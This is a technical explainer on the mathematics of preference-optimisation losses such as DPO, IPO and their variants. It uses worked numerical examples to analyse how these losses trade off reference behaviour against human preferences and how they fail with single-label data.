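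Without the Bradley-Terry model, the IPO endpoint can depend on the opponents. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, a reference that mostly produces B makes A the winner, while one that mostly produces C makes B the winner. Hu and colleagues note that the opponents need not come from π_ref. In practice, the endpoint depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset. In the earlier example, if A, B and C meet one another equally often, the rewards become 0.67, 0.53 and 0.30, which hardly changes the path. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO minimiser doesn't depend on these frequencies, because one set of rewards fits every pair exactly.

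### Why no ratio-based loss reaches π*

DPO and IPO could both have failed because of their particular curves. Theorem 3.6 rules this out: no ratio-based loss meets the strong criterion. Hu and colleagues prove it by looking at the best value of the log-ratio gap, log u_w − log u_l, for a pair of responses. Call this value B(λ). Rearranging the definition gives

π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) = exp(B(λ)) · π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)

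If B(λ) stays finite as λ approaches its lower limit, the policy's odds are still a multiple of the reference's odds, so changing the reference changes the policy, whereas π* depends only on human preferences. The policy stops depending on the reference only if B(λ) goes to infinity, and then one response in the pair takes all the probability, which gives π^δ at best.

This proof takes μ to be the logarithm, although the theorem covers every increasing μ and therefore all of f-DPO. A short argument with two references extends it. Suppose a prompt has only the responses A and B, and people prefer A two to one, so π* is (2/3, 1/3). Write d for the gap μ(u_A) − μ(u_B). The expected loss is

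(2/3)·ψ(d, λ) + (1/3)·ψ(−d, λ)

The reference appears here only inside d, so the best d is the same for every reference. If the reference already equals π*, both ratios must stay at 1, so d must be zero. If the reference is (1/2, 1/2), reaching π* requires ratios of 4/3 and 2/3, so d must be positive. No single value of d therefore works for both references. DPO's best gap is 0.69/λ, which is correct for the (1/2, 1/2) reference at λ = 1 but correct for the reference equal to π* only as λ goes to infinity. This assumes that there is a single best gap and that the policy can reach it.

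Changing μ affects how quickly the policy collapses as λ falls, although all three losses compared here still end at π^δ. With an even reference, DPO at λ = 0.1 gives A 99.9% of the probability, while the forward-KL version of f-DPO gives it 93%. The chi-squared μ, combined with DPO's ψ, gives A all of the probability once λ falls to about 0.17.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about all reference policies, so a ratio-based loss may still reach π* at some λ for a particular reference. The simplest example is a uniform reference, which cancels out of the DPO formula and leaves exactly π* at λ = 1. Hu and colleagues use this case in a proof about training constraints. If we restricted λ to values of 1 and above, DPO would range from π* to the uniform reference, as the strong criterion requires. The theorem is therefore true only if the criterion must hold for every reference.

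More generally, DPO gives π* at a chosen λ only if the reference is proportional to π* raised to the power 1 − 1/λ. At λ = 2, the reference must be a flattened version of π*, here about (0.47, 0.33, 0.19). That is conceivable for a model that ranks the responses correctly but spreads probability too evenly among them. Below λ = 1 the power is negative, so the reference would have to favor the responses that people like least. At λ = 0.1 the power is −9, and the reference would have to give C more than ten million times the probability of A, so DPO's minimiser will not happen to equal π* at the settings developers commonly use.

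The endpoint matters even though a developer can get close to π* in the running example by stopping at λ = 1.2. The best λ depends on both the reference and the preferences, so it differs from prompt to prompt, but training uses one λ for all of them. With a reference of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), DPO at λ = 1.2 gives about (0.45, 0.25, 0.30), so C gets three times the right probability.

A different objection is that the minimiser still contains the information needed to recover π*. Raising each probability in the DPO minimiser at λ = 0.1 to the power 0.1 and rescaling gives (0.604, 0.302, 0.094), which is very close to π*. Slocum and colleagues call this kind of operation a global temperature because it acts on the probabilities of whole responses. Ordinary temperature works token by token, and they show that it can be a poor substitute. In their example, a DPO model sampled at a temperature of 1.4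 began a story about a doctor and trailed off into non-words and fragments of code. The correction is therefore mostly of theoretical interest for long texts.

### The three-response experiment

Hu and colleagues checked the results by training policies on the running example. The example is a bandit problem, in which the policy picks from a fixed set of options and generates no text. Their policy had three adjustable numbers, one per response, which a softmax turned into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. They trained it with Adam, an optimiser that scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients. They compared DPO, IPO, EXPO and the version of f-DPO based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. They trained f-DPO for 3,000 passes through the data because it converged more slowly, and the others for 1,000.

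At λ = 10^−5, DPO, IPO and f-DPO all went to π^δ, while EXPO settled close to π*. At λ = 100, all four stayed near π_ref. As λ increased between these values, only EXPO moved smoothly from π* to π_ref, which it can do because its loss has a separate term for each.

The runs agree well with theory, but in a problem this small the formulas already give the answer. The runs mainly show that an ordinary optimiser moves toward the predicted minimum, and they can't show that it gets there. At λ = 10^−5, the DPO minimiser has a log-odds of about 69,000 between A and B. Adam typically changes a parameter by about the learning rate in one step, here 0.001, so reaching that value would take tens of millions of steps. The curve looks converged on a plot long before then, because a log-odds of 10 already gives A 99.995% of the pair's probability.

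The choice of optimiser also matters. At the start of training, each pair's weight in the DPO gradient is λ/2, or 0.000005. Plain gradient descent with the same learning rate would therefore barely change the model, and a reader of the plot might wrongly conclude that DPO stays at the reference when λ is tiny. IPO's gradients are instead very large, because its target gap is 1/(2λ) = 50,000 and its squared loss starts at up to 2.5 billion. Hu and colleagues limited the size of the gradients in all their runs and warn that IPO's dependence on 1/(2λ) can make training unstable.

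The runs at λ = 100 are the weakest evidence. Training started from π_ref, so a policy that ends there may do so because π_ref minimises the loss or only because training didn't move it. Starting from another policy would distinguish these explanations.

### Running the test on a new loss

The same example can test any loss that we can write down for one pair. The test takes a few lines of code and no language model.

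1. Set π* to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and π_ref to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Avoid a uniform reference, because DPO would then hit π* at λ = 1.
2. Write the expected loss over the three pairs, counting each pair equally. Include both possible labels, weighted by the preference probabilities: 2/3 and 1/3 for A and B, 6/7 and 1/7 for A and C, 3/4 and 1/4 for B and C. This removes sampling noise. If the loss has a term for unlabelled responses, average it over π_ref.
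3. Solve for the minimiser by hand if possible. Otherwise fix C's softmax parameter at zero and minimise over the other two numerically, from at least two starting policies. If the answers differ, the optimiser has not converged or the loss has more than one minimum.
4. Repeat for values of λ spaced by factors of ten, toward both limits. If λ has a bounded range, such as 0 to 1, take values ever closer to each end.
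5. Look at the log-odds as well as the probabilities. On the way to π*, the log-odds of A over B settle at 0.69. On the way to π^δ, they keep growing as λ shrinks.
6. Change π_ref to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and repeat. The policy at the preference end must stay the same, and the one at the reference end must change to the new π_ref.

The last step is to change the reference, which helps identify results that held only by chance. For DPO at λ = 1, this change moves the minimiser from (0.63, 0.32, 0.05) to (0.50, 0.25, 0.25).

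It is also important to test the function that the optimiser actually differentiates. For example, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* defines an objective as the average, under the policy, of reward divided by probability, minus a KL penalty. When the average is written as a sum, the probabilities cancel and leave the total of all rewards, which is a constant. The reference model would then maximise the objective at any positive penalty strength. For probabilities to follow rewards as intended, training has to treat the division by probability as a fixed weight when it computes the gradient.

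The loss that Slocum and colleagues propose makes a good trial run. They call the method soft preference learning, and it gives the policy and the reference separate weights, α and β:

−log σ( α log( π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) ) − β log( π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The loss's minimiser is proportional to π_ref^(β/α)·π*^(1/α). When α = β, the loss is DPO, which fails the test. With α fixed at 1, the minimiser is π* at β = 0 for either reference, but a large β exaggerates whatever the reference favors instead of returning the reference itself. At β = 10, the minimiser is about (0.67, 0.33, 0.00) with the original reference and puts nearly all the probability on C with the changed one.

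With α = 1 + β, the minimiser is π* at β = 0 and approaches π_ref as β grows, so the trade-off parameter covers both ends. At β = 1 the minimiser is (0.501, 0.354, 0.145), with every probability between its two end values. In RLHF terms, this is the reward-plus-entropy objective of Xiao and colleagues with a KL penalty of strength β added. A loss can therefore meet the strong criterion and still closely resemble DPO, as long as it does not depend on the policy and the reference only through their ratio. Passing the test does not guarantee better text. In their training runs, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1, and they suspect that label noise is one reason quality fell at larger α.

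## Testing whether good behaviour survives while weak behaviour improves

The interpolation tests follow a single prompt as λ changes, but a training set has many prompts, and the reference model handles some better than others. Ideally, training would preserve the model's behaviour on the prompts it handles well and improve it on the rest. Hu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, no ratio-based loss can do both.

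### The preservation theorem

Call a prompt good if the reference policy already equals π* there, and bad if it doesn't. Take any ratio-based loss with one fixed λ, and suppose that its minimiser is closer to π* than the reference is on the bad prompts. The theorem says that the minimiser then differs from π* on the good ones, whichever measure of distance we use. The formal version in the 2025 paper has four conditions:

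1. Every prompt is either good or bad.
2. The dataset contains a single pair of responses for each prompt.
3. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and no preference is unanimous.
4. At least one good prompt and one bad prompt have the same preference probability.

For a prompt with responses y1 and y2, let p be the probability that people prefer y1, and let d be the difference μ(u_1) − μ(u_2) between their transformed ratios. The expected loss on that prompt is

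p·ψ(d, λ) + (1 − p)·ψ(−d, λ)

When d is zero, the two ratios are equal and the policy keeps the reference's odds. The policy must change those odds to improve the bad prompt, so the best d there is not zero. π_ref and π* enter the expected loss only through d, so if the good prompt has the same p, its loss is the same function of d and has the same minimum. The best d on the good prompt is therefore also not zero, and the policy moves away from odds that were already right.

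This resembles the earlier argument that used two references to show why no ratio-based loss reaches π*, except that the references now belong to two prompts in the same dataset instead of being alternatives for one prompt. The proof also assumes that each prompt has only the two responses in its pair, because otherwise the policy could shift probability to or from a third response without changing d. Hu and colleagues write that the single-pair condition can be relaxed, but they do not work out the general case.

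### The condition that the 2024 version lacked

The 2024 version of the theorem has only the first three conditions. Yet its proof includes the claim that the minimisations on the good and bad prompts have the same answer, which doesn't follow if their preference probabilities differ.

The 2024 theorem is false as stated, but adding the fourth condition repairs it. For a counterexample, suppose people and the reference model both split evenly between the two responses to the good prompt. On the bad prompt, people prefer the first response two to one, but the reference model again splits evenly. At λ = 1, DPO multiplies the reference model's odds by the human odds. The odds therefore stay at 1 to 1 on the good prompt and move to 2 to 1 on the bad one, so both match human preferences exactly.

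The theorem requires two prompts to have exactly the same preference probability, but a weaker condition is enough for most losses in use. The slope of the expected loss at d = 0 is (2p − 1)·ψ′(0), where ψ′(0), the slope of ψ at zero, is −λ/2 for DPO and −1/λ for IPO. So unless p is exactly one half, the loss falls as soon as the policy leaves the reference in the direction that the majority favours. Hu and colleagues make the same observation informally for DPO and IPO.

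If ψ is convex and flat at zero, the reference minimises the loss on every prompt, so training changes nothing. A convex ratio-based loss therefore either never moves the policy or changes its behaviour on every prompt that the reference already handles well and on which people don't split evenly.

This argument doesn't depend on the bad prompts. The loss is a sum over prompts, and a policy that can represent any distribution can minimise each term separately, so damage on the good prompts isn't a trade-off for improvement on the bad ones. It happens because DPO applies the same kind of push to both, even though the good ones needed no further correction.

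### What DPO does to a good and a bad prompt

Suppose both prompts have the target π* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) from the earlier examples. The reference is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) on the bad prompt, as before, and equals π* on the good prompt. Corresponding pairs of responses have the same preference probabilities on both prompts, as the fourth condition requires.

We measure the error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. This is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. The reference model has an error of 0.20 on the bad prompt and 0 on the good one.

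| λ | Error on the bad prompt | Error on the good prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (π_ref) | 0.200 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.137 | 0.055 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 0.103 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.183 | 0.115 |
| 0.5 | 0.191 | 0.285 | 0.238 |
| 0.1 | 0.399 | 0.400 | 0.399 |

At λ = 1, DPO removes about three quarters of the error on the bad prompt. On the good prompt, it moves the policy from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). If the two prompts are equally common, the average error increases. The best single setting, about λ = 1.8, lowers the average error only from 0.100 to 0.089. Below about λ = 0.48, DPO increases the error even on the bad prompt.

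The pattern follows from the formula for the DPO minimiser, which is proportional to π_ref · (π*)^(1/λ). Where the reference equals π*, this becomes (π*)^(1 + 1/λ). On the good prompt, people prefer A to C six to one, but the trained policy's odds of A over C are 36 to 1 at λ = 1 and about 363 million to 1 at λ = 0.1.

### The experiment by Hu and colleagues

Hu and colleagues tested whether good behaviour survives by training on a good prompt, the one used above, and a bad prompt, which came up equally often. The policy had three separate parameters for each prompt, so learning on the bad prompt could not affect behaviour on the good one. On the bad prompt, π* was (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and the reference was (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

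On the good prompt, DPO, IPO and the Jensen-Shannon version of f-DPO drifted further from π* as λ decreased. Only EXPO preserved behaviour on the good prompt while improving it on the bad one. Its loss is minimised by π* wherever the reference model is already right.

The drift agrees with the theorem, but this bad prompt is a poor test of the claim that improvement in one place makes behaviour worse in another. Its first and third responses are equally popular, and the reference's only mistake is to produce the first three times as often as the third. When people split evenly between two responses, the DPO minimiser keeps the reference's odds between them, so the ratio stays at 3 to 1 at every λ. Training only takes probability away from the second response, which already had the right amount. At λ = 1 the minimiser is (0.67, 0.11, 0.22), and the total-variation error has grown from 0.20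 to 0.27, approaching 0.35 as λ goes to zero.

Exact DPO therefore does not improve this bad prompt at any value of λ, at least in total variation. The same is true of IPO and f-DPO, which also leave the odds between equally popular responses unchanged. The theorem assumes that the loss improves the bad prompt, so its premise never holds here. The experiment does show that ratio-based losses cannot correct an imbalance between two answers that people like equally. Replacing the bad prompt with the one in the table above would have tested the theorem.

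### RLHF has the same fault

Hu and colleagues offer two explanations. In the abstract, they blame the reparameterisation, the step in which DPO replaces the reward with a formula in terms of the policy. When discussing the theorem, they instead blame these losses' use of the same regularisation everywhere, however good the reference model is.

Only the second explanation fits. Suppose a developer knows the true reward r*, does no reparameterisation, and exactly maximises reward minus λ times the KL divergence. The best policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(r*/λ), which is also the DPO minimiser. On the good prompt at λ = 1, RLHF therefore gives the same distribution as DPO, (0.78, 0.20, 0.02).

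The KL penalty cannot prevent the drift because it is flat at its minimum. If the policy moves a small distance ε from the reference, the penalty grows in proportion to ε², while the expected reward can grow in proportion to ε. For a small enough step, the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. The policy stays at the reference only if all its responses have the same reward, or if λ is infinite.

Soft preference learning, the loss with separate weights α and β for the policy and the reference, is further evidence that the reparameterisation is not to blame. We can derive this loss with the same kind of reparameterisation as DPO, starting from an objective that also rewards entropy. With α = 1 + β, the loss's minimiser raises π_ref to the power β/(1 + β) and π* to the power 1/(1 + β). These powers sum to 1, so when the two policies are equal, the minimiser equals them. DPO's powers, 1 and 1/λ,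 always sum to more than 1. At β = 1, soft preference learning leaves the policy unchanged on the good prompt and reduces the error on the bad one from 0.20 to 0.10.

### Is the drift a fault at all?

A defender of DPO can argue that the drift is intended. The Bayesian reading of the KL penalty implies that a policy that already leans toward A should lean further when people choose A. Someone whose target is π^δ would add that a reference of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) was not good to begin with. By this standard, DPO does no damage on either prompt, because it raises the probability of A on both, and raises it more as λ falls.

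Win rates favour π^δ, so they would support the defender's position. On the good prompt, people would prefer the trained policy's response at λ = 1 to the reference's about 55% of the time.

The disagreement is about the endpoint, and whether that endpoint is better depends on the task. Moving A from 60% to 78% improves the model if A is the one correct answer, but reduces variety if the prompt is a matter of taste. The Bayesian defence is also weak for matters of taste, because the reference already equals π* and updating it on the same preferences counts them twice.

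To test whether a new loss preserves good behaviour, we can reuse the three-response test with π_ref set to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The minimiser should stay at π_ref for every λ. This test applies only if the developer wants π*, since a developer who wants π^δ should want the policy to move.

### When weak behaviour improves too little

The same formula also produces the opposite error. Define a policy's margin on a labelled pair as log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). A positive margin means that the preferred response is the more probable one. In terms of margins, the DPO minimiser satisfies

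margin of the policy = margin of the reference + (reward gap)/λ

Training adds (reward gap)/λ to the reference's margin, whatever that margin was. Suppose that three people in four prefer the first response, which gives a reward gap of 1.10, and that λ is 0.1. Training then adds 11 to the margin, so the policy reaches the target of 1.10 only if the reference started at −9.9. If the reference started higher, the policy overshoots, as on the good prompt. If it started at −40, the policy ends at −29 and still gives the rejected response about four trillion times the probability of the preferred one.

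Such margins are realistic for whole responses, because each is a sum over many tokens. They also affect training, because a pair's weight in the DPO gradient depends on how far the policy's margin has risen above the reference's. In the example that started at −40, the weight is λ/2 at first. When the margin reaches −10, the weight is 0.047λ, less than a tenth of its initial value, although the rejected response is still 22,000 times as probable as the preferred one.

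Yuan, Yu and colleagues call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026). They describe a pair as pessimistic if the reference prefers the rejected response. Users sample from the trained policy, so they never benefit from an improvement that is only relative to the reference. Dropping the reference from the loss would fix the problem but also remove what stabilises training.

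Their compromise, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces the reference's margin with zero whenever that margin is negative, and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. In the example with a margin of −10, this raises the pair's weight from 0.047λ to 0.73λ. Yuan and colleagues report higher win rates than DPO and better results on measures tied to what the model would produce, including the share of evaluation pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

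HyPO helps most where the reference is wrong, but it doesn't solve the preservation problem. Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, and people prefer A two to one. The table gives the minimisers of the expected loss over both possible labels, at λ = 1, for two references.

| Reference's probability of A | π* | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (good prompt) | 67% | 80% | 76% |
| 10% (bad prompt) | 67% | 18% | 54% |

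HyPO recovers most of the missing probability on the bad prompt. It still overshoots on the good prompt, though a little less than DPO. The overshoot is smaller because a third of the labels favour B. The reference's margin is negative for those labels, so HyPO resets it to zero, which gives them more influence.

### How often the reference ranks a pair wrongly

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine when the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response in these same pairs the higher probability. By the formula above, it does so only when the reference's margin exceeds −(reward gap)/λ. They argue that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if every pair in the dataset satisfies this condition.

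Yang and colleagues' condition is useful, but it is better read as a test of whether the optimum that DPO and RLHF share ranks a pair correctly. It doesn't determine whether the two methods agree. The researchers concede in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of the optimal policy's margin. They claim the methods disagree because the DPO loss on a labelled pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so DPO's optimal margin is infinite while RLHF's is finite. If the label never varies, that is true of every pair, including those that satisfy the condition. If people disagree and the dataset reflects their disagreement, the expected DPO loss has a finite minimum at exactly the RLHF optimum, even when that optimum favours the rejected response.

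With λ = 0.1, 45.5% of the pairs in a widely used preference dataset violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reference model's margins had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the mean correction from the reward was only 0.20.

That correction is suspiciously small. At λ = 0.1 it implies a mean reward gap of 0.02, at which raters would split 50.5 to 49.5. The reward scores probably use a different scale from Bradley-Terry rewards. A more typical gap of 1.10 would give a correction of 11. If the margins follow a normal distribution, about 37% of the pairs would then still violate the condition, so the broad finding would still hold.

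These violations may not all reflect bad behaviour, because longer responses have far lower probabilities whatever their quality. If the margins depend mostly on length and wording, the reference model will rank nearly half of all pairs wrongly even when it rarely produces bad text. A negative margin on one pair is therefore weak evidence of what users see.

### Training from deliberately worsened references

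Yang and colleagues also deliberately made the reference worse. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset. They then used the resulting model as both the reference and the starting point for preference training on the remaining data, with the labels unchanged. The share of pairs that violated the condition rose to 52.9%, 56.8% and 60.0%, respectively.

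They compared DPO with their own constrained preference optimization (CPO), which adds a reward for positive margins to the RLHF objective. The resulting loss subtracts a positive number inside DPO's logistic function, so a pair keeps a large gradient weight for longer. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions.

| Data used to worsen the reference | DPO | CPO |
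|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The large difference between the methods is consistent with DPO's updates weakening too early. During training, Yang and colleagues tracked the share of pairs on which the policy had improved on the reference but still preferred the rejected response. The share rose at first under both methods, then fell quickly under CPO. Under DPO, many pairs stayed just short of a positive margin.

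The results are weaker evidence that a bad reference itself harms DPO. The worsened model was also the starting point of training, and each increase in corruption left less clean data. GPT-4.1 replaced the original judge model, which had been withdrawn, and there is no GPT-4.1 score for DPO with an undamaged reference. CPO does have such a score, 34.0%, which shows that it also lost more than six points at the mildest level of corruption. With the undamaged reference and the original judge, CPO led DPO by only 26.6% to 25.1%.

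Another difficulty is that CPO's formula subtracts γ times the sum of 1/π_ref(y_w|x) and 1/π_ref(y_l|x), with γ fixed at 0.25 in the experiments. If a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, then 1/π_ref is about 10^30, and the gradient could not usefully distinguish one pair from another. The code presumably uses a smaller quantity, such as an average over tokens, but the paper's guarantees do not directly apply to it. The main guarantee, a positive margin on every pair in the dataset, also cannot hold if some raters chose A over B and others chose B over A.

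The same paper tests a clipped reference, which is the same change that HyPO makes. It reached a length-adjusted win rate of 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO with the same judge. This seems at odds with Yuan and colleagues' positive results but doesn't contradict them, because they compared HyPO with DPO and this test has no DPO score. Yang and colleagues also propose a second loss but report no experiments on it. It replaces the reference's margin with a smooth approximation to the maximum of that margin and γ. When γ is close to zero, this loss is almost the same as HyPO.

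### A separate λ for each pair

The preservation theorem applies to a loss with one fixed λ, so letting λ vary between pairs avoids it. Setting the margin in the DPO formula equal to the human reward gap gives the value that would reach π* exactly:

λ = (reward gap) / (reward gap − margin of the reference)

Both quantities refer to the response that most people prefer. If people prefer response A two to one and the reference gives A 10%, the formula yields λ = 0.24, and DPO moves A to the correct 67%. If the reference already gives A 67%, the denominator is zero and λ must be infinite. If the reference gives A 90%, the formula yields λ = −0.46. A negative λ would mean training against the majority's preference, so no ordinary setting of λ can correct a reference that already gives the preferred response too much probability.

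The formula also needs the reward gap for each pair, which requires several labels per pair or a reliable reward model. A developer who has either could fit the policy to the preference probabilities directly. The method makes more sense as a rough rule, with a small λ for prompts where the reference is clearly wrong and a large λ where it is about right. In the three-response example, using λ = 1 on the bad prompt and an infinite λ on the good one lowers the average error from 0.100 to 0.024, while the best shared λ gives 0.089.

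The sign of the reference's margin, which HyPO uses, works poorly for this sorting. It identifies pairs that the reference ranks wrongly, but it doesn't distinguish a reference that gives answer A the correct probability of 67% from one that gives it 99%. For questions with only a few possible answers, all short, a developer can do better by collecting many labels and comparing the vote shares with how often the reference gives each answer.

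### Updating the reference during training

Another repair is to update the reference repeatedly as the policy improves, as in a method by Gorbatovski and colleagues (2024) that Hu and colleagues mention. Each update returns the gradient weight of every pair to λ/2, so premature satisfaction has to build up again from the new reference.

Suppose that training converges, the result becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. Under the DPO formula, the policy after k rounds is proportional to π_ref · (π*)^(k/λ), which is the same policy that a single round with λ/k would produce. For the pair that started at a margin of −40, with a reward gap of 1.10 and λ = 0.1, four rounds add 44 and bring the margin to about +4. A pair that started at the correct margin of 1.10 also gains 44 and ends at about 45.

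In the three-response example at λ = 1, the error on the good prompt rises from 0.183 after one round to 0.285 after two and 0.340 after three. The error on the bad prompt falls to 0.047 after the first round, then rises to 0.191 and 0.287. Updating the reference therefore corrects pairs that DPO would leave badly wrong, but it also lets the policy drift further from the original model on every other prompt. Stopping each round before convergence slows both the correction and the drift, so it does not provide one without the other. A developer who updates the reference should compare the policy with the original reference on prompts that were already good, because a comparison with the latest reference shows only the most recent drift.

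## What one label per pair does to the trade-off

The interpolation and preservation results assume the preference probabilities are known. Most datasets contain only two responses to each prompt and one rater's choice between them. Hu and colleagues give Anthropic's public dialogue data as an example. In such a dataset, the preferred response wins 100% of its comparisons, whether nearly everyone would choose it or only 51% of people would. Training with DPO pushes the policy toward that 100%, and λ then stops controlling where the policy ends up.

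### A loss with no lowest point

For a pair with a single label, we can rewrite the DPO loss as

log( 1 + ( π(y_l|x)/π(y_w|x) · π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) )^λ )

If π(y_w|x) stays at any positive value while π(y_l|x) shrinks toward zero, the power also shrinks toward zero, and the loss approaches its lower bound of zero. This happens for every positive λ and every reference that gives both responses positive probability.

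Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the Bradley-Terry model, which represents a 100% preference as an infinite reward gap. Dividing that gap by λ leaves it infinite, so the KL penalty has no effect. The penalty is already weak when preferences are nearly unanimous, because moving a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the reward gap, as much as moving one from 50% to 91%.

Changing the divergence doesn't prevent this failure. The f-DPO derivation requires an f′ that is invertible and undefined at zero, and Hu and colleagues show that f′(u) must then fall to minus infinity as u approaches zero. Sending the rejected response's probability to zero therefore drives the loss to its minimum under every such divergence.

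A few extra labels help less than one might expect. If 80% of people prefer A to B, two raters agree 68% of the time, and all three of three raters agree 52% of the time. Even with five labels per pair, 33% of such pairs would still look certain because all five raters would agree.

### Where the probability can go

In the earlier example, the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to responses A, B and C. Suppose one rater preferred A to B and nobody compared C with either. The table compares three policies by their DPO loss and by the KL penalty that RLHF would apply to each, λ · KL(π‖π_ref).

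| Policy (A, B, C) | DPO loss, λ = 0.1 | DPO loss, λ = 10 | KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | KL penalty, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 (π_ref) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.00000002 | 0.02 | 2.3 |
| 0.01, 0.00001, 0.98999 | 0.41 | about 10^−30 | 0.15 | 15.5 |

The last policy almost never gives the answer the rater chose. It has the lowest DPO loss of the three because it makes A a thousand times as probable as B, and C does not appear in the loss. Raising λ from 0.1 to 10 multiplies its KL penalty by 100 but takes its DPO loss almost to zero. A developer who raises λ for safety therefore gets a loss that approaches zero sooner and still does not penalize C.

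In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter. Under these assumptions, they show that a policy minimises the DPO loss exactly when it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a positive probability. That positive probability can be arbitrarily small, so nearly all the probability can go to responses outside the dataset. In their account, λ can slow the optimiser down but can't change what it converges to.

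Which of these solutions the policy moves toward in training depends on the model. If A, B and C have separate softmax parameters, gradient descent raises A's and lowers B's by equal amounts and leaves C's unchanged. When A is a thousand times as probable as B, the policy is about (0.983, 0.001, 0.016). Its DPO loss is 0.41, the same as that of the policy that nearly always answers C. Training reaches the first, harmless policy here only because the parameters are independent.

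Language models share parameters between responses. Fisch and colleagues study the simplest case, a bag-of-words model, which has one parameter per word and ignores word order. Suppose its vocabulary is "a", "good", "bad" and "film", all equally likely at first, and a rater prefers "a good film" to "a bad film". The two responses differ by one word, so training raises the parameter for "good", lowers the one for "bad" and leaves the others unchanged. Once the preferred response is 22,000 times as probable as the rejected one, the model writes "good good good" 96% of the time and "a good film" 0.004% of the time.

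Fisch and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for the bag-of-words model. Probability moves to strings made only of the words that most distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one. They also prove that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls during training, though the probability itself may rise for a while, in this example from 1.6% to 2.2%, before it collapses. Real networks take word order into account, so the example shows how the collapse can happen but gives little indication of how large the effect is in practice.

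### What IPO repairs and what it leaves open

IPO's target gap of 1/(2λ) is finite even when the preference is unanimous. In the example, this makes A about 1.6 times as probable as B at λ = 1 and 148 times as probable at λ = 0.1. The trade-off parameter therefore has an effect again, and the odds of A over B approach the reference model's as λ grows.

Azar and colleagues tested this on three responses with one label for each pair. The first response beat both others, and the second beat the third. They trained for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. DPO put all the probability on the winner at every λ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when λ was large. A second experiment was meant to show that DPO removes a response that never wins, but its stated dataset doesn't fit that purpose because it holds only two opposite labels for a single pair. With those labels, both losses keep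 the reference's odds for the pair and don't depend on the third response. The reported curves would make sense if the third response had also lost a comparison.

With one label per pair, IPO's finite target gap is the same for every pair, however strong the preference behind the label. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, these are the only two responses, and the reference model gives them equal probability. With the full preference probabilities and λ = 0.1, the target gap is 1.7, or odds of about 5 to 1 for A. With one label, the target gap is 5, or odds of 148 to 1 for whichever response the label favors, and one time in three that is B.

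Under IPO, an extra label can also weaken the preference it should strengthen. Fisch and colleagues consider a chain in which A beats B and B beats C, starting from an even reference. Adding the label that A beats C brings A and C closer together, because the loss now has the same target gap for all three pairs, and the three targets can't all be met at once. At λ = 1, the odds of A over C fall from 2.7 to 1.9.

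IPO also doesn't determine the probability of C in the single-label example. The policies (0.79465, 0.00535, 0.2) and (0.009933, 0.000067, 0.99) both make A about 148 times as probable as B, so both minimise the loss at λ = 0.1, up to rounding. Azar and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. Their proof that IPO has a unique minimiser requires the labelled responses to cover everything the reference can produce, and without that condition there are infinitely many minimisers.

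### Coverage

DPO and IPO are offline losses, computed on a fixed set of responses rather than on samples from the current policy. RLHF's second stage is online, because it samples from the policy, scores the samples and computes the KL penalty on them. If the policy starts to answer C, the objective immediately includes the penalty on C, and the reward model must also give C a score. With rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5 for A, B and C and λ = 1, the unique RLHF optimum is (0.60, 0.22, 0.18).

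That score is a guess, since nobody compared C with anything. If the reward model wrongly gives C a 2, the optimum assigns half the probability to C. RLHF therefore determines the probability of responses outside the data, but can get it wrong. Researchers call the result overoptimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while the text gets worse.

The risk depends on coverage, meaning how well the labelled responses represent those that a policy would give. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it for a policy π by the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses:

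C(π) = Σ_y π(y|x)² / π_ref(y|x)

The reference scores 1, and higher values mean worse coverage. The policy (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) scores 1.4, always answering A scores 2.5, and the policy that nearly always answers C scores 4.9. Scores can be much larger for whole texts. A policy that always gives one response y scores 1/π_ref(y|x), which is about 10^30 if y has 100 tokens and the reference gives each a probability of one half. If a policy never makes any response more than ten times as probable as the reference does, it scores at most 10.

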